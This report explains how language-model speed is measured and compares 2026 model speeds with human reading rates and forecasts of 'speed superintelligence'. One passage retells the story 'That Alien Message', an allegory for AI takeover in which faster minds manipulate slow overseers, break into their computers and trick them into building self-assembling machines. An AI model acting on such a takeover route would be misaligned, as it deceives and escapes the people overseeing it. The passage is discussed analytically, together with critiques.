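# How Fast Language Models Think, and What a Much Faster Mind Could Do

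## How the speed of a language model is measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They write their output one small piece at a time, and anyone can time the pieces. The timings matter for convenience and also for a debate about what machine minds could do. Some writers argue that such minds could one day run thousands of times faster than people. Others argue that machines' main advantage is that a company can run many copies at once, or that experiments, factories and institutions will limit how quickly events move, however quickly a machine thinks. In this debate, "fast" can refer to several quantities, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

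### Tokens, prefill and decode

A token is a small piece of text, such as a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. It averages about three quarters of an English word, so 300 words make roughly 400 tokens. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and the same sentence can yield more tokens with one than with another. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares more than 250 models, used to count every model's output with a single tokenizer. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* changed in November 2026, and the company now uses the count each provider reports, where there is one. Tokens per second are therefore not exactly comparable between different models.

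When a request arrives, the model has the whole prompt, including the user's question and any documents or instructions that come with it, so it can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. This stage is called prefill, and it ends with the first token of the reply. In the next stage, called decode, the model produces the rest of the reply one token at a time. It runs each new token through all its layers, using stored results from the earlier tokens, to get the next token, and it stops when it produces a token that marks the end. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. A reply of 400 tokens ordinarily takes about 400 forward passes, which have to happen in order because the model cannot compute token 200 before it has token 199.

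Some services generate text faster with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks the predictions in one pass. The speedup depends on the kind of text, which is one reason Artificial Analysis varies the prompts in its speed tests.

### One user's wait and the whole system's output

Serial speed is the number of tokens per second in a single stream. Token latency is its inverse: at 50 tokens a second, a new token appears every 20 milliseconds. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output, and it takes in the trip across the network, any queue at the provider's end, and prefill. Wall-clock time is what an outside observer's clock shows from start to finish. For a single reply, these fit together in one line:

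wall-clock time ≈ time to first token + (number of tokens ÷ serial speed)

A reply of 500 tokens at 100 tokens a second, after a wait of 5 seconds, takes 10 seconds in all.

Some published speeds combine the two terms. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* listed the tokens per second that arrive after the first chunk, which would be 100 for the reply above. Since 3 November 2026 the company has divided the tokens by the whole duration of the request, including the wait for the first chunk, so the same reply would score 50. Older and newer speeds are therefore not directly comparable, and the gap between them is widest for models with long waits and short replies.

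Throughput is the total number of tokens per second that a system produces across all the streams it serves at once. If one machine serves 200 people at 25 tokens a second each, its throughput is 5,000 tokens a second, but each person waits 20 seconds for a 500-token reply, not counting the time to first token. If the owner admits only 20 people and each stream then runs at 100 tokens a second, throughput falls to 2,000 tokens a second and the wait falls to 5 seconds. If the owner instead buys a second machine and fills it with another 200 people, throughput doubles but everyone still waits 20 seconds.

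These figures are only an illustration, but the trade-off is real. Artificial Analysis forbids providers to run its test requests in smaller batches than ordinary customers get, because that would speed up each request. When it loads a system with many requests at once, it reports the system's total output and the speed of each query separately.

In conversation, the delay before a model's first token can matter more than how fast it writes the rest. The essay *Ultra Instinct*, written at the robot maker 1X, put this time to first token at about 500 milliseconds for a large chatbot model in mid-2025, which allows roughly two reactions a second. Human conversation switches about five to ten times a second. A model with that delay would still lag noticeably in conversation even if it wrote 750 tokens a second.

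### Reasoning tokens

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. These reasoning tokens take time like any others, and a provider may hide them, so that the user sees only a pause. A model that writes 50 tokens a second and answers a question directly in 300 tokens takes 6 seconds to decode its answer. A second model that writes 200 tokens a second, but produces 6,000 reasoning tokens before its own 300-token answer, takes 31.5 seconds. The user waits about five times as long for the second model to finish, even though it writes tokens four times as fast.

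Real gaps have been even larger. In *Trends Across the AI Frontier*, a talk on Artificial Analysis' measurements, Hill-Smith and Cameron (2025) compared two OpenAI models of that year on a 500-token workload. GPT-4.1, which writes no reasoning tokens, took a median of 4.7 seconds to complete its response. The reasoning model o4-mini, on its high setting, took over 40 seconds, probably because it wrote many more tokens. On the same suite of seven tests, GPT-4.1 wrote 7 million tokens and o4-mini wrote 72 million.

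The delay adds up when an agent, a model working in a loop with tools, needs the result of each call before making the next. In an example from Hill-Smith and Cameron, 30 calls take five minutes at 10 seconds each and 30 seconds at one second each. These totals leave out the time a real agent spends waiting for searches, programs and file transfers between calls. Artificial Analysis also excludes this tool time from its speed figures for multi-step work.

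Partly for such reasons, tokens per second is no longer the obvious main measure of speed. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* reported speed as minutes per task, and latency as the time to the first *answer* token, including any time spent on reasoning. The four fastest entries per task all ran on a "low" setting, while the four with the highest intelligence scores all ran on "high" or above.

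### How fast people read, speak and type

People usually compare a language model's speed with human reading speed, which they have tended to overestimate. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction, which has shorter words, at 260. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. Reading aloud is slower, at 183 words a minute. Brysbaert also found no evidence that readers have several distinct speeds, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it.

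*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a survey of human information rates from the California Institute of Technology, gives 160 words a minute for speech and 120 for typing. The speech figure is a recommended pace for narrating a presentation, so ordinary talk may well be faster. The typing figure is for an advanced typist copying a manuscript, who does not have to compose the text.

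A token is about three quarters of a word, so Brysbaert's reading speed of 238 words a minute is just under 4 words a second, or about 5.3 tokens a second. A model that produces 54 tokens a second therefore writes at about 10 times reading speed, and one that produces 750 writes at about 140 times.

| Human activity | Words a minute | Tokens a second | 54 tokens a second, as a multiple | 750 tokens a second, as a multiple | Source of the human rate |
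|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reading, fiction | 260 | 5.8 | 9 | 130 | Brysbaert |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | 10 | 140 | Brysbaert |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 4.1 | 13 | 180 | Brysbaert |
| Narration | 160 | 3.6 | 15 | 210 | Zheng and Meister |
| Copy typing, advanced | 120 | 2.7 | 20 | 280 | Zheng and Meister |

These multiples are rough because people read at different speeds. A rate of 54 tokens a second is about 8 times the speed of someone who reads 300 words a minute, and about 14 times that of someone who reads 175. The figure of three-quarters of a word per token is also an average for English prose, and it can be far off for computer code or other languages.

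### Ten bits a second

Because words are a clumsy unit for comparing minds, Zheng and Meister estimated how much information human behaviour carries in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In their example, a typist produces 2 words a second, at 5 characters a word and about 1 bit a character, which makes about 10 bits a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each new character carries only about 1 bit, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1951. Typists depend on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random characters.

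People process information at similar rates in quite different activities, roughly 10 to 18 bits a second. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspects it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he takes in 65 bits, at 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10 bits a second.

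*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, defines such a rate as the uncertainty that a person removes each second about the outcome of a task. In typing, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not.

The rate varies a fair amount by activity, though. In Zheng and Meister's own table, reading comes to between 28 and 45 bits a second, and speech across 17 languages to 39. These are the activities closest to what a language model does, and their rates are roughly three to four times the headline figure.

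The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski also disputed the estimate itself in a 2025 reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". Sauerbrei had told The New York Times in 2024 that counting the unconscious control of the body would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Paradromics, which makes brain-computer interfaces and so has a commercial stake in the question, estimates about 465 bits a second for the body, based on fourteen groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second. This is probably too high, because the position of a knee now largely determines its position a tenth of a second later, but even a fifth of it would be far above ten. The dispute matters less for a comparison with language models, because writing and reasoning in text are conscious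 tasks, for which Sauerbrei accepted the low figure.

The same arithmetic works for a model's output. A token of English is nearly four characters, so at one bit per character it carries nearly four bits. A model producing 54 tokens a second therefore produces about 200 bits a second, and one producing 750 tokens produces nearly 3,000 bits, which is in the range of the "kilobits/s" that Zheng and Meister expect of future machines. *Ultra Instinct* instead equates 10 bits a second with one token a second from a vocabulary of 1,024, which assumes that every token is equally likely. If we account for the predictability of English, the typist's 10 bits a second equal 2.7 tokens a second.

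People have only one stream of thought. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, according to research that Zheng and Meister review. Meister told Scientific American that the slowness of human thought would be less puzzling if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at ten bits a second each, and that almost nothing is known about why they cannot. A person's throughput, the total rate across all streams, is therefore the same as their serial speed, the rate of a single stream. A machine that serves 200 users at once has a throughput 200 times its serial speed.

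### What the conversion leaves out

A speed of "ten times reading speed" does not show that a model thinks ten times as fast as a person, partly because it compares the model's writing with the person's reading. Prefill is the closer match for human reading. A person needs about half an hour to read a document of 10,000 tokens. If a model returns its first token two seconds after receiving the document, it has processed all of it in two seconds or less, which is more than 900 times as fast. Human writing speed is hard to measure, because someone who reads a page in two minutes may need an hour to write one, and most of that hour is spent on thought that produces no words to count.

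A token also isn't a fixed amount of thought. A large model does far more arithmetic per token than a small one, and a typical model does about as much for a comma as for the last digit of a hard sum. Models differ in how many tokens they use on the same problem. Hill-Smith and Cameron reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 130 million tokens on the seven tests where o4-mini used 72 million. At equal serial speed, Gemini would have taken nearly twice as long.

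## How fast language models run in 2026

Leading models in 2026 mostly write 45 to 90 tokens a second on standard service, roughly 8 to 17 times as fast as people read. That is fast enough for someone reading an answer on a screen, but slow for an agent that must write 100,000 tokens to finish a job. Several companies now sell a faster version of the same model at a higher price, and some smaller models exceed 1,000 tokens a second. Most of the highest figures come from the companies selling these services.

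### Standard service

Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, at up to 54 tokens a second that month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the same time, and it runs at 55 to 69 tokens a second, depending on how much reasoning the user asks for, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

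The reported speed of a single model can vary a good deal. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported about 91 tokens a second for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. Two months later, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), an announcement by the chip maker Cerebras, described 750 tokens a second as 11 times Fable 5's published speed, which would make that speed about 68. The difference may come from the reasoning setting or how busy Anthropic's machines were.

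GPT-6 Astra also appeared to slow down. By 23 November, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* listed speeds between 45 and 49 tokens a second. The apparent drop is at least partly because the newer figures include the wait before the first token.

Some cheaper or lighter models are several times faster on standard service. In June, MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis measurements, listed Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 tokens a second and xAI's Grok 4.3 at 212.

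### Fast tiers

On 13 August OpenAI announced a much faster service for GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertises up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the Standard speed, on Cerebras chips that keep the whole model in their own memory. Both figures are maximums claimed by OpenAI, and together they imply a Standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. At first, OpenAI gave access only to a small group of customers.

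OpenAI added an Ultrafast mode to GPT-6 Astra in October. Harris (2026) claims in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that it runs at up to 8 times the Standard speed. Harris writes for Nvidia, whose chips run the service, and gives no figure in tokens per second. If Standard speed is the 54 tokens per second measured in September, Ultrafast would reach at most about 430 tokens per second.

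OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. The company claims that their Ultrafast mode runs at up to 4.5 times the standard speed, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, a Russian news report. The advertised multiple has dropped from 14 to 8 to 4.5 in about three months, but the speed may not have fallen as much, because each multiple is relative to a different model's standard speed. OpenAI also offers the newest version far more widely, to subscribers on its $200 and $500 monthly plans, so it may be spreading its fast capacity over more people.

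OpenAI and Anthropic both sell a smaller speedup under the name "fast mode". OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises up to 2.5 times the usual speed for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic claimed the same multiple for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, according to *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”* on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports roughly 2.5 times the usual speed for Opus 5, or about 130 tokens a second. The measured speed of a related model is similar. Er put 750 tokens a second at five times the published speed of Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which implies about 150 tokens a second for that mode.

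The phone maker Xiaomi had claimed a higher speed than OpenAI two months earlier. Its MiMo-V2.5-Pro has a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute each token. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reported that the model's UltraSpeed mode generated over 1,000 tokens a second, and peaked at 1,200 in demonstrations, on a single ordinary server with eight graphics processors. No outside party had published a test of the speed when the article appeared.

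### Small and experimental models

Smaller models can run even faster. Some generate text by diffusion, starting with a passage of blanks and filling in many tokens at each pass instead of writing them one at a time. In February, Artificial Analysis measured Inception's diffusion model, Mercury 2, at 809 tokens a second. By June the figure that MEO Advisors republished was 1,075, although Artificial Analysis had since lengthened the prompts in its default test from 1,000 tokens to 10,000. Also in June, Willison timed Google's DiffusionGemma, which returned 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 a second including the wait.

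Celeris-1 was faster than any of these in late October, when Artificial Analysis' *Celeris* put it at 1,538 tokens a second. It scored only 6 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50. The Canadian company Taalas claims the highest speed, 17,000 tokens a second, for a chip with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B from July 2024, built directly into it. In one second, that is nearly 13,000 words, which a typical reader would need more than 50 minutes to read.

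| Model and service | Date in 2026 | Tokens a second | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, standard | June | 91 | Artificial Analysis, measured |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | Mid-year | 52.8 | Reported in *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | September | 54 | Artificial Analysis, measured |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 23 November | 45–49, counting the first wait | Artificial Analysis, measured |
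| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | Early November | 55–69 | Artificial Analysis, measured |
| Grok 4.3, standard | 7 June | 212 | Artificial Analysis, through MEO Advisors |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, standard | 7 June | 222 | Artificial Analysis, through MEO Advisors |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | August | About 150 | Calculated from Er |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 13 August | Up to 750 | OpenAI, vendor's claim |
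| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | 1 October | Up to 8 times standard (about 430) | Harris, vendor's claim |
| GPT-6.2 Ultrafast | 17 November | Up to 4.5 times standard | OpenAI's claim, through The Geek |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro UltraSpeed | 9 June | Over 1,000 | Xiaomi's claim, through Gizchina |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model | 21 February | Over 1,200 | OpenAI's claim, through Willison |
| Mercury 2 | 7 June | 1,075 | Artificial Analysis, through MEO Advisors |
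| Celeris-1 | Late October | 1,538 | Artificial Analysis, measured |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 20 February | 17,000 | Taalas' claim, through Willison |

### What speed costs

Prices for extra speed vary widely. Xiaomi charged three times its normal price for about ten times the speed, according to Gizchina. This was a two-week trial for approved applicants, so the price may be a poor guide to the cost of running the service. In August 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot offered a version of its Kimi K2 model that wrote 40 tokens a second instead of 10. Moonshot charged twice the normal price at first and planned to charge four times the normal price from September, according to Willison.

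Anthropic's fast mode ran Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times its standard speed for six times the price. It cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with the standard $5 and $25. OpenAI charges double for fast mode on GPT-6 Astra. The standard rates, listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, are $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Customers who can wait pay half the standard rates through OpenAI's Batch and Flex services.

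Fast mode can be worth six times the standard price to someone whose time is expensive. Gizchina puts Opus 4.6 at 71 tokens a second on standard service. At that speed, 10,000 output tokens take 141 seconds and cost 25 cents, while in fast mode they take 56 seconds and cost $1.50. The customer pays $1.25 to save about 85 seconds, or roughly $53 per hour saved, which is less than many firms spend on an hour of an experienced programmer's time. The real bill would be higher, because fast mode also multiplies the price of input tokens, and an agent may read the same files many times.

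### Where the gains in speed went

The leading models have not become noticeably faster in tokens per second. In 2025, Hill-Smith and Cameron measured GPT-4.1 at about 106 tokens per second, including the initial wait. That October, the coding-tool company Windsurf advertised its SWE-1.5 model as running at up to 950 tokens per second, 13 times the speed of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which implies about 73 tokens per second for Sonnet. Standard speeds in 2026 are mostly similar to those of GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, or lower.

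However, any given model can now run much faster than before. In August 2024 Cerebras offered Llama 3.1 8B at 1,800 tokens a second, and Willison measured 1,833 in his own test. Eighteen months later, Taalas' 17,000 is more than nine times as fast. The comparison slightly overstates the gain, because Taalas' chip stores the model's parameters at very low precision, which can make the answers worse.

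Services that compete on speed have used much of this progress to run larger models. The table below lists some of the fastest offerings of their time for models with at least 70 billion parameters. All speeds are vendors' claims, the last taken from Gizchina and the others from Willison.

| Date | Model and host | Parameters | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3 tool-use model, Groq | 70 billion | 330 |
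| August 2024 | Llama 3.1, Cerebras | 70 billion | 450 |
| October 2024 | Llama 3.1, Cerebras | 70 billion | 2,000 |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large 2, Cerebras | 123 billion | Over 1,100 |
| August 2025 | Qwen3-Coder, Cerebras | 480 billion | 2,000 |
| June 2026 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi | 1 trillion | Over 1,000 |

Since October 2024 the speeds have stayed between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens a second, while the models' parameter counts have grown about fourteenfold. The number of parameters used for each token has grown less, because Qwen3-Coder uses only 35 billion of its 480 billion at a time, and Xiaomi's model also uses only some of its parameters. The closed models may have stayed at 50 to 100 tokens a second because they grew too, but this is a guess, since OpenAI does not disclose the size of GPT-6 Astra.

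Longer reasoning and longer jobs also take more time. Artificial Analysis estimated that Claude Fable 5 wrote about 139,000 output tokens per task in AA-Briefcase, which tests models on work such as building financial models and board presentations. That is over 100,000 words, the length of a novel. At 91 tokens a second, writing it takes about 25 minutes.

Some developers have recently cut token use instead. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent in its coding index. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

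### Minutes per task

Time per task takes account of both speed and the number of tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* defines it as follows, with reasoning tokens included in the count:

time per task = weighted average, over all tests in the index, of (tokens per task ÷ output speed)

GPT-6 Astra generates 45 to 49 tokens a second on all five of its reasoning settings, but its time per task varies widely with the number of tokens it writes. Artificial Analysis found that it takes 3.1 minutes per task on the lowest setting and 19.2 minutes on the highest, because it writes about five times as many tokens on the highest. From the lowest setting to the highest, the wait for the first token of the answer rises from 3 seconds to 200, and the index score rises from 43 to 57. The middle setting scores 52 and takes 6.6 minutes per task, so the highest setting takes nearly three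 times as long to score five points more.

On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard on 23 November, the ten highest-scoring models with published times took between 10 and 41.5 minutes per task. The fastest, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 57. The slowest, Claude Fable 5.2, had the highest score, 65. GPT-6.2 Astra came second with 62 and took 14.1 minutes. Fable scored three points higher than Astra, but took nearly three times as long and cost more than six times as much, at $26.54 per task against $4.00.

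Eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of Astra's highest setting in about half the time. If this improvement came entirely from shorter reasoning, a table of serial speeds would not show it.

But slower models are not always more capable. Solar Pro 4, from the Korean company Upstage, took 63.5 minutes per task and scored 14, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took 1.6 minutes and scored 12. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro took 43.7 minutes and scored 30, even though Xiaomi had advertised 1,000 tokens a second for the model's predecessor five months earlier. The leaderboard normally uses the speed of the developer's ordinary service, and few customers ever had access to UltraSpeed.

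Artificial Analysis estimates these minutes from token counts and typical speeds rather than timing the test runs. The estimates leave out the time tools take to run, so a model that makes many slow tool calls will look faster in this ranking than it would to a user.

### All the streams together

A person using one of these models sees a single stream of perhaps 50 tokens a second. The providers together process about a hundred million times as much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collected the available counts in May for *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Google said it was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its platforms, or about 900 million words. The newsletter Exponential View estimated 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers, which is about 5 billion tokens a second, or nearly 4 billion words.

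At the ordinary reading speed of 238 words a minute, close to a billion people would have to read day and night to keep up with those words. The total is about 40,000 words a day for each person in the world.

Most of this text is probably input, which the models read rather than write. Google's count very likely includes both input and output. Epoch AI assumed eight input tokens for each output token, which gives about 130 million output tokens a second. That is nearly 100 million words a second, or what 37 million people would produce by talking without pause. The share of output could be higher for short searches, which make up many of Google's requests.

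Some workplaces use far more tokens than average. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimated from this that the models wrote around a million tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. Reading one day's share would take a person more than 50 hours, so the employees could have read only a small part of it.

The totals have also grown much faster than the speed of any single stream has. Both Google's count and Exponential View's rose about tenfold in a year. If that pace continued after May, providers would have been processing around 15 billion tokens a second by late November.

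The supply of chips is growing more slowly than demand. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce if they ran one open model with a trillion parameters. If each user received at least 35 tokens a second, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for very long ones. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4 times a year. If demand keeps growing tenfold, providers will have less capacity for fast tiers, which give each customer a larger share of a machine, and extra speed may become more expensive.

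## The view that machine minds could run thousands of times faster than people

Leading models write about 50 tokens a second, roughly ten times as fast as people read. Several writers on AI think a machine with human abilities could do decades of thinking in a day, because computer hardware switches far faster than nerve cells fire. Forecasts for particular years have used much lower speeds, mostly between 5 and 50 times human speed, and some services in 2026 already write that fast.

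### Speed superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "speed superintelligence" to a mind that can do what a human mind does, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a brain detailed enough to think as that brain would. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Milan (2024) quotes the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*.

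The arithmetic is correct for a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person. An ordinary reader needs about seven hours for a 100,000-word book, so this mind would need about 2.5 seconds. A four-hour afternoon would give it the equivalent of 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work, which is enough time for nearly any thesis.

To such a mind, the physical world would seem almost still. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup. The fast mind watches the cup sink towards the carpet for several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. He exaggerates a little, because a cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like 75 minutes to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed.

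| Event | Ordinary time | At 10,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cup falls one metre | 0.45 seconds | 75 minutes | 5 days |
| A person speaks a 15-word sentence | 5.6 seconds | 16 hours | 65 days |
| A working day | 8 hours | 9 years | 910 years |
| A full day | 24 hours | 27 years | 2,700 years |

Such a mind would find talking to people as tedious as watching the cup. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, mentions that the mind could cope by having a very small body or by living in a virtual world.

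Bostrom also describes a collective superintelligence, made of many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice at any speed. The reading group's guide suggests that a faster mind is usually at least as useful as more minds. Someone who thinks ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. A fast mind can also do ten people's jobs one after another, but ten people cannot split a job in which each step depends on the last. The researcher Ege Erdil disagrees and argues that machines' real advantage is that there can be many of them.

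Bostrom thinks each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a fast mind could use some of its extra time to design a better one. In a separate essay, he writes that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, but that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter even more than this speed.

### That Alien Message

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, published a short story in 2008, *That Alien Message*, in which humanity is the fast mind. People have an average IQ of 140, and one in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People read the changes as a binary message. Within five hours they notice that it roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, and they work out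 that it is a picture. The message ends after six weeks and about 4.2 million bits.

The second picture comes ten years later. By then physicists have guessed the geometry of the world that the first picture shows, and the first 128 bits of the second fit one of their two leading theories. They use the second picture to work out how objects move, and the third to correct their equations. The fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

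Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, although it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that inference has a limit, because each new bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But a few million bits can rule out a great deal, and he thinks people come nowhere near this limit.

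In the rest of the story, the alien senders turn out to be slow and not very clever. Humanity learns their psychology, persuades them to provide internet access and breaks into their computers. It then sends designs to their laboratories and tricks one of the aliens into mixing the contents of some vials, which produces tiny self-assembling machines. The takeover lasts three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity.

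That is a speed ratio of about 60 billion, six million times larger than the lower of Bostrom's two figures. When humanity spends a century on the aliens' version of the protein folding problem, about a twentieth of a second passes outside. The fast thinkers are also a whole civilisation of unusually intelligent people, so the story cannot show what speed would achieve alone.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputes the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about ten billion times that force. A webcam would show both apples falling straight down, not towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's law that masses attract. The observations that favoured Einstein over Newton came from Mercury's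 orbit and starlight passing close to the sun, and astronomers needed telescopes and an eclipse to make them. titotal agrees that, given the same observations, an AI could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did, but says it would still have needed the experiments.

titotal reads Yudkowsky as saying that the machine would think general relativity fairly likely, which is stronger than having it on a list of candidates. Against that reading the objection succeeds, because no amount of thinking about three frames will reveal a force too small for them to show. It matters less for a real AI, which would begin with the published results of centuries of experiments. How much such a machine could discover by thinking harder about existing data is still unknown.

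### From transistors to a factor of 10,000

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more directly for large speedups in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the basic parts of computers and brains. Transistors, the switches in a chip, can switch on and off billions of times a second. Even the fastest neurons, they write, fire only about a hundred times a second. At one billion times a second, a transistor would switch ten million times between two firings of such a neuron.

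One switch cannot do the work of one spike, so Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a large difference. They suppose that hundreds of transistors represent a neuron's state, and that these have to change 1,000 times, one change after another, for each spike. The speedup is then:

speedup = transistor switches per second ÷ (spikes per second × serial steps per spike)

= 1,000,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

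Only steps that have to happen in order count here. A brain does a vast number of things at once, but a designer can match that by adding transistors that work in parallel, which takes no more time. The speedup falls from a million with 10 serial steps per spike to 100 with 100,000. Some neurons fire several hundred times a second in short bursts, which would reduce the factor of 10,000 to a few thousand.

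Yudkowsky and Soares discuss several weaknesses in their argument. A simple machine that recorded only which neurons were firing would run at the full speed of its transistors, but it probably could not do a brain's work, and with hard-wired rules it could not learn. Their figure of 1,000 steps covers the information a spike carries, but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Scientists don't agree on how many steps that computation takes. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in series, because biological computation tends to be much more parallel than serial.

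They offer the figure as a lower bound on what physics allows, and do not forecast when anyone will build such a machine. They also say they are not predicting that a full simulation of a neuron would take 1,000 steps. The argument shows that thinking itself does not have to happen at human speed, but leaves open whether engineers can build a useful mind whose thoughts need so few steps in a row.

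Current language models are far from this bound. GPT-6 Astra produces 54 tokens a second, or one about every 18.5 milliseconds, which is long enough for the neurons in the argument to fire about twice. A chip like Nvidia's H100, which runs at 1.74 billion cycles a second, goes through 32 million cycles in that time. Each token takes so many cycles largely because the chip has to move so much data.

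### A program in ten milliseconds

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, starts from a demonstration on Cerebras hardware in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters generated 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. Gwern lists ways to shorten this time and would not be surprised if together they cut it to about 10 milliseconds, which would be 150 times faster. A battery-powered virtual reality headset already renders a new frame about every 10 milliseconds.

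Much of the saving would come from generating fewer tokens. Engineers could design a programming language for models with a vocabulary so large that a whole program takes only a handful of tokens. They could also train the model to do in a few forward passes what it now does in a long chain of written reasoning. At the original 1,500 tokens a second, the model could generate 15 tokens in 10 milliseconds.

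The other time savings come from making each pass faster. Developers can remove parts of the model that contribute little. Chip makers can build the model's parameters permanently into a chip, then run the chip at a higher clock speed with heavy cooling. Several of these smaller models could attempt the task at once and another model could pick the best answer, which would recover some of the quality lost by shrinking them.

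Gwern has not tested the combination, and the savings may not fully multiply, since a model that has already lost most of its layers, for example, has less left to remove. Gwern also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs this quickly, and offers the estimate mainly to show how much improvement is possible.

Some items on the list have since reached the market, most clearly in Taalas' chip, which has a model built into it. A response that takes 1.5 seconds at 1,500 tokens a second would take about 130 milliseconds at the 17,000 that Taalas claims. That is just short of halfway to Gwern's figure on a logarithmic scale. However, the built-in model has about a ninth as many parameters as the one in the demonstration, so the comparison overstates the newer chip's advantage.

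### Forecasts of 5 to 125 times human speed

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (June 2023), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected language models in 2030 to process words 5 times as fast as people think, and put the middle half of his estimates between 0.5 and 20 times. He took human thinking speed to be 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. To measure the speed of the models of the time, he and a colleague had them count upwards from 1. GPT-4 wrote 8 tokens a second and GPT-3.5 wrote 27.

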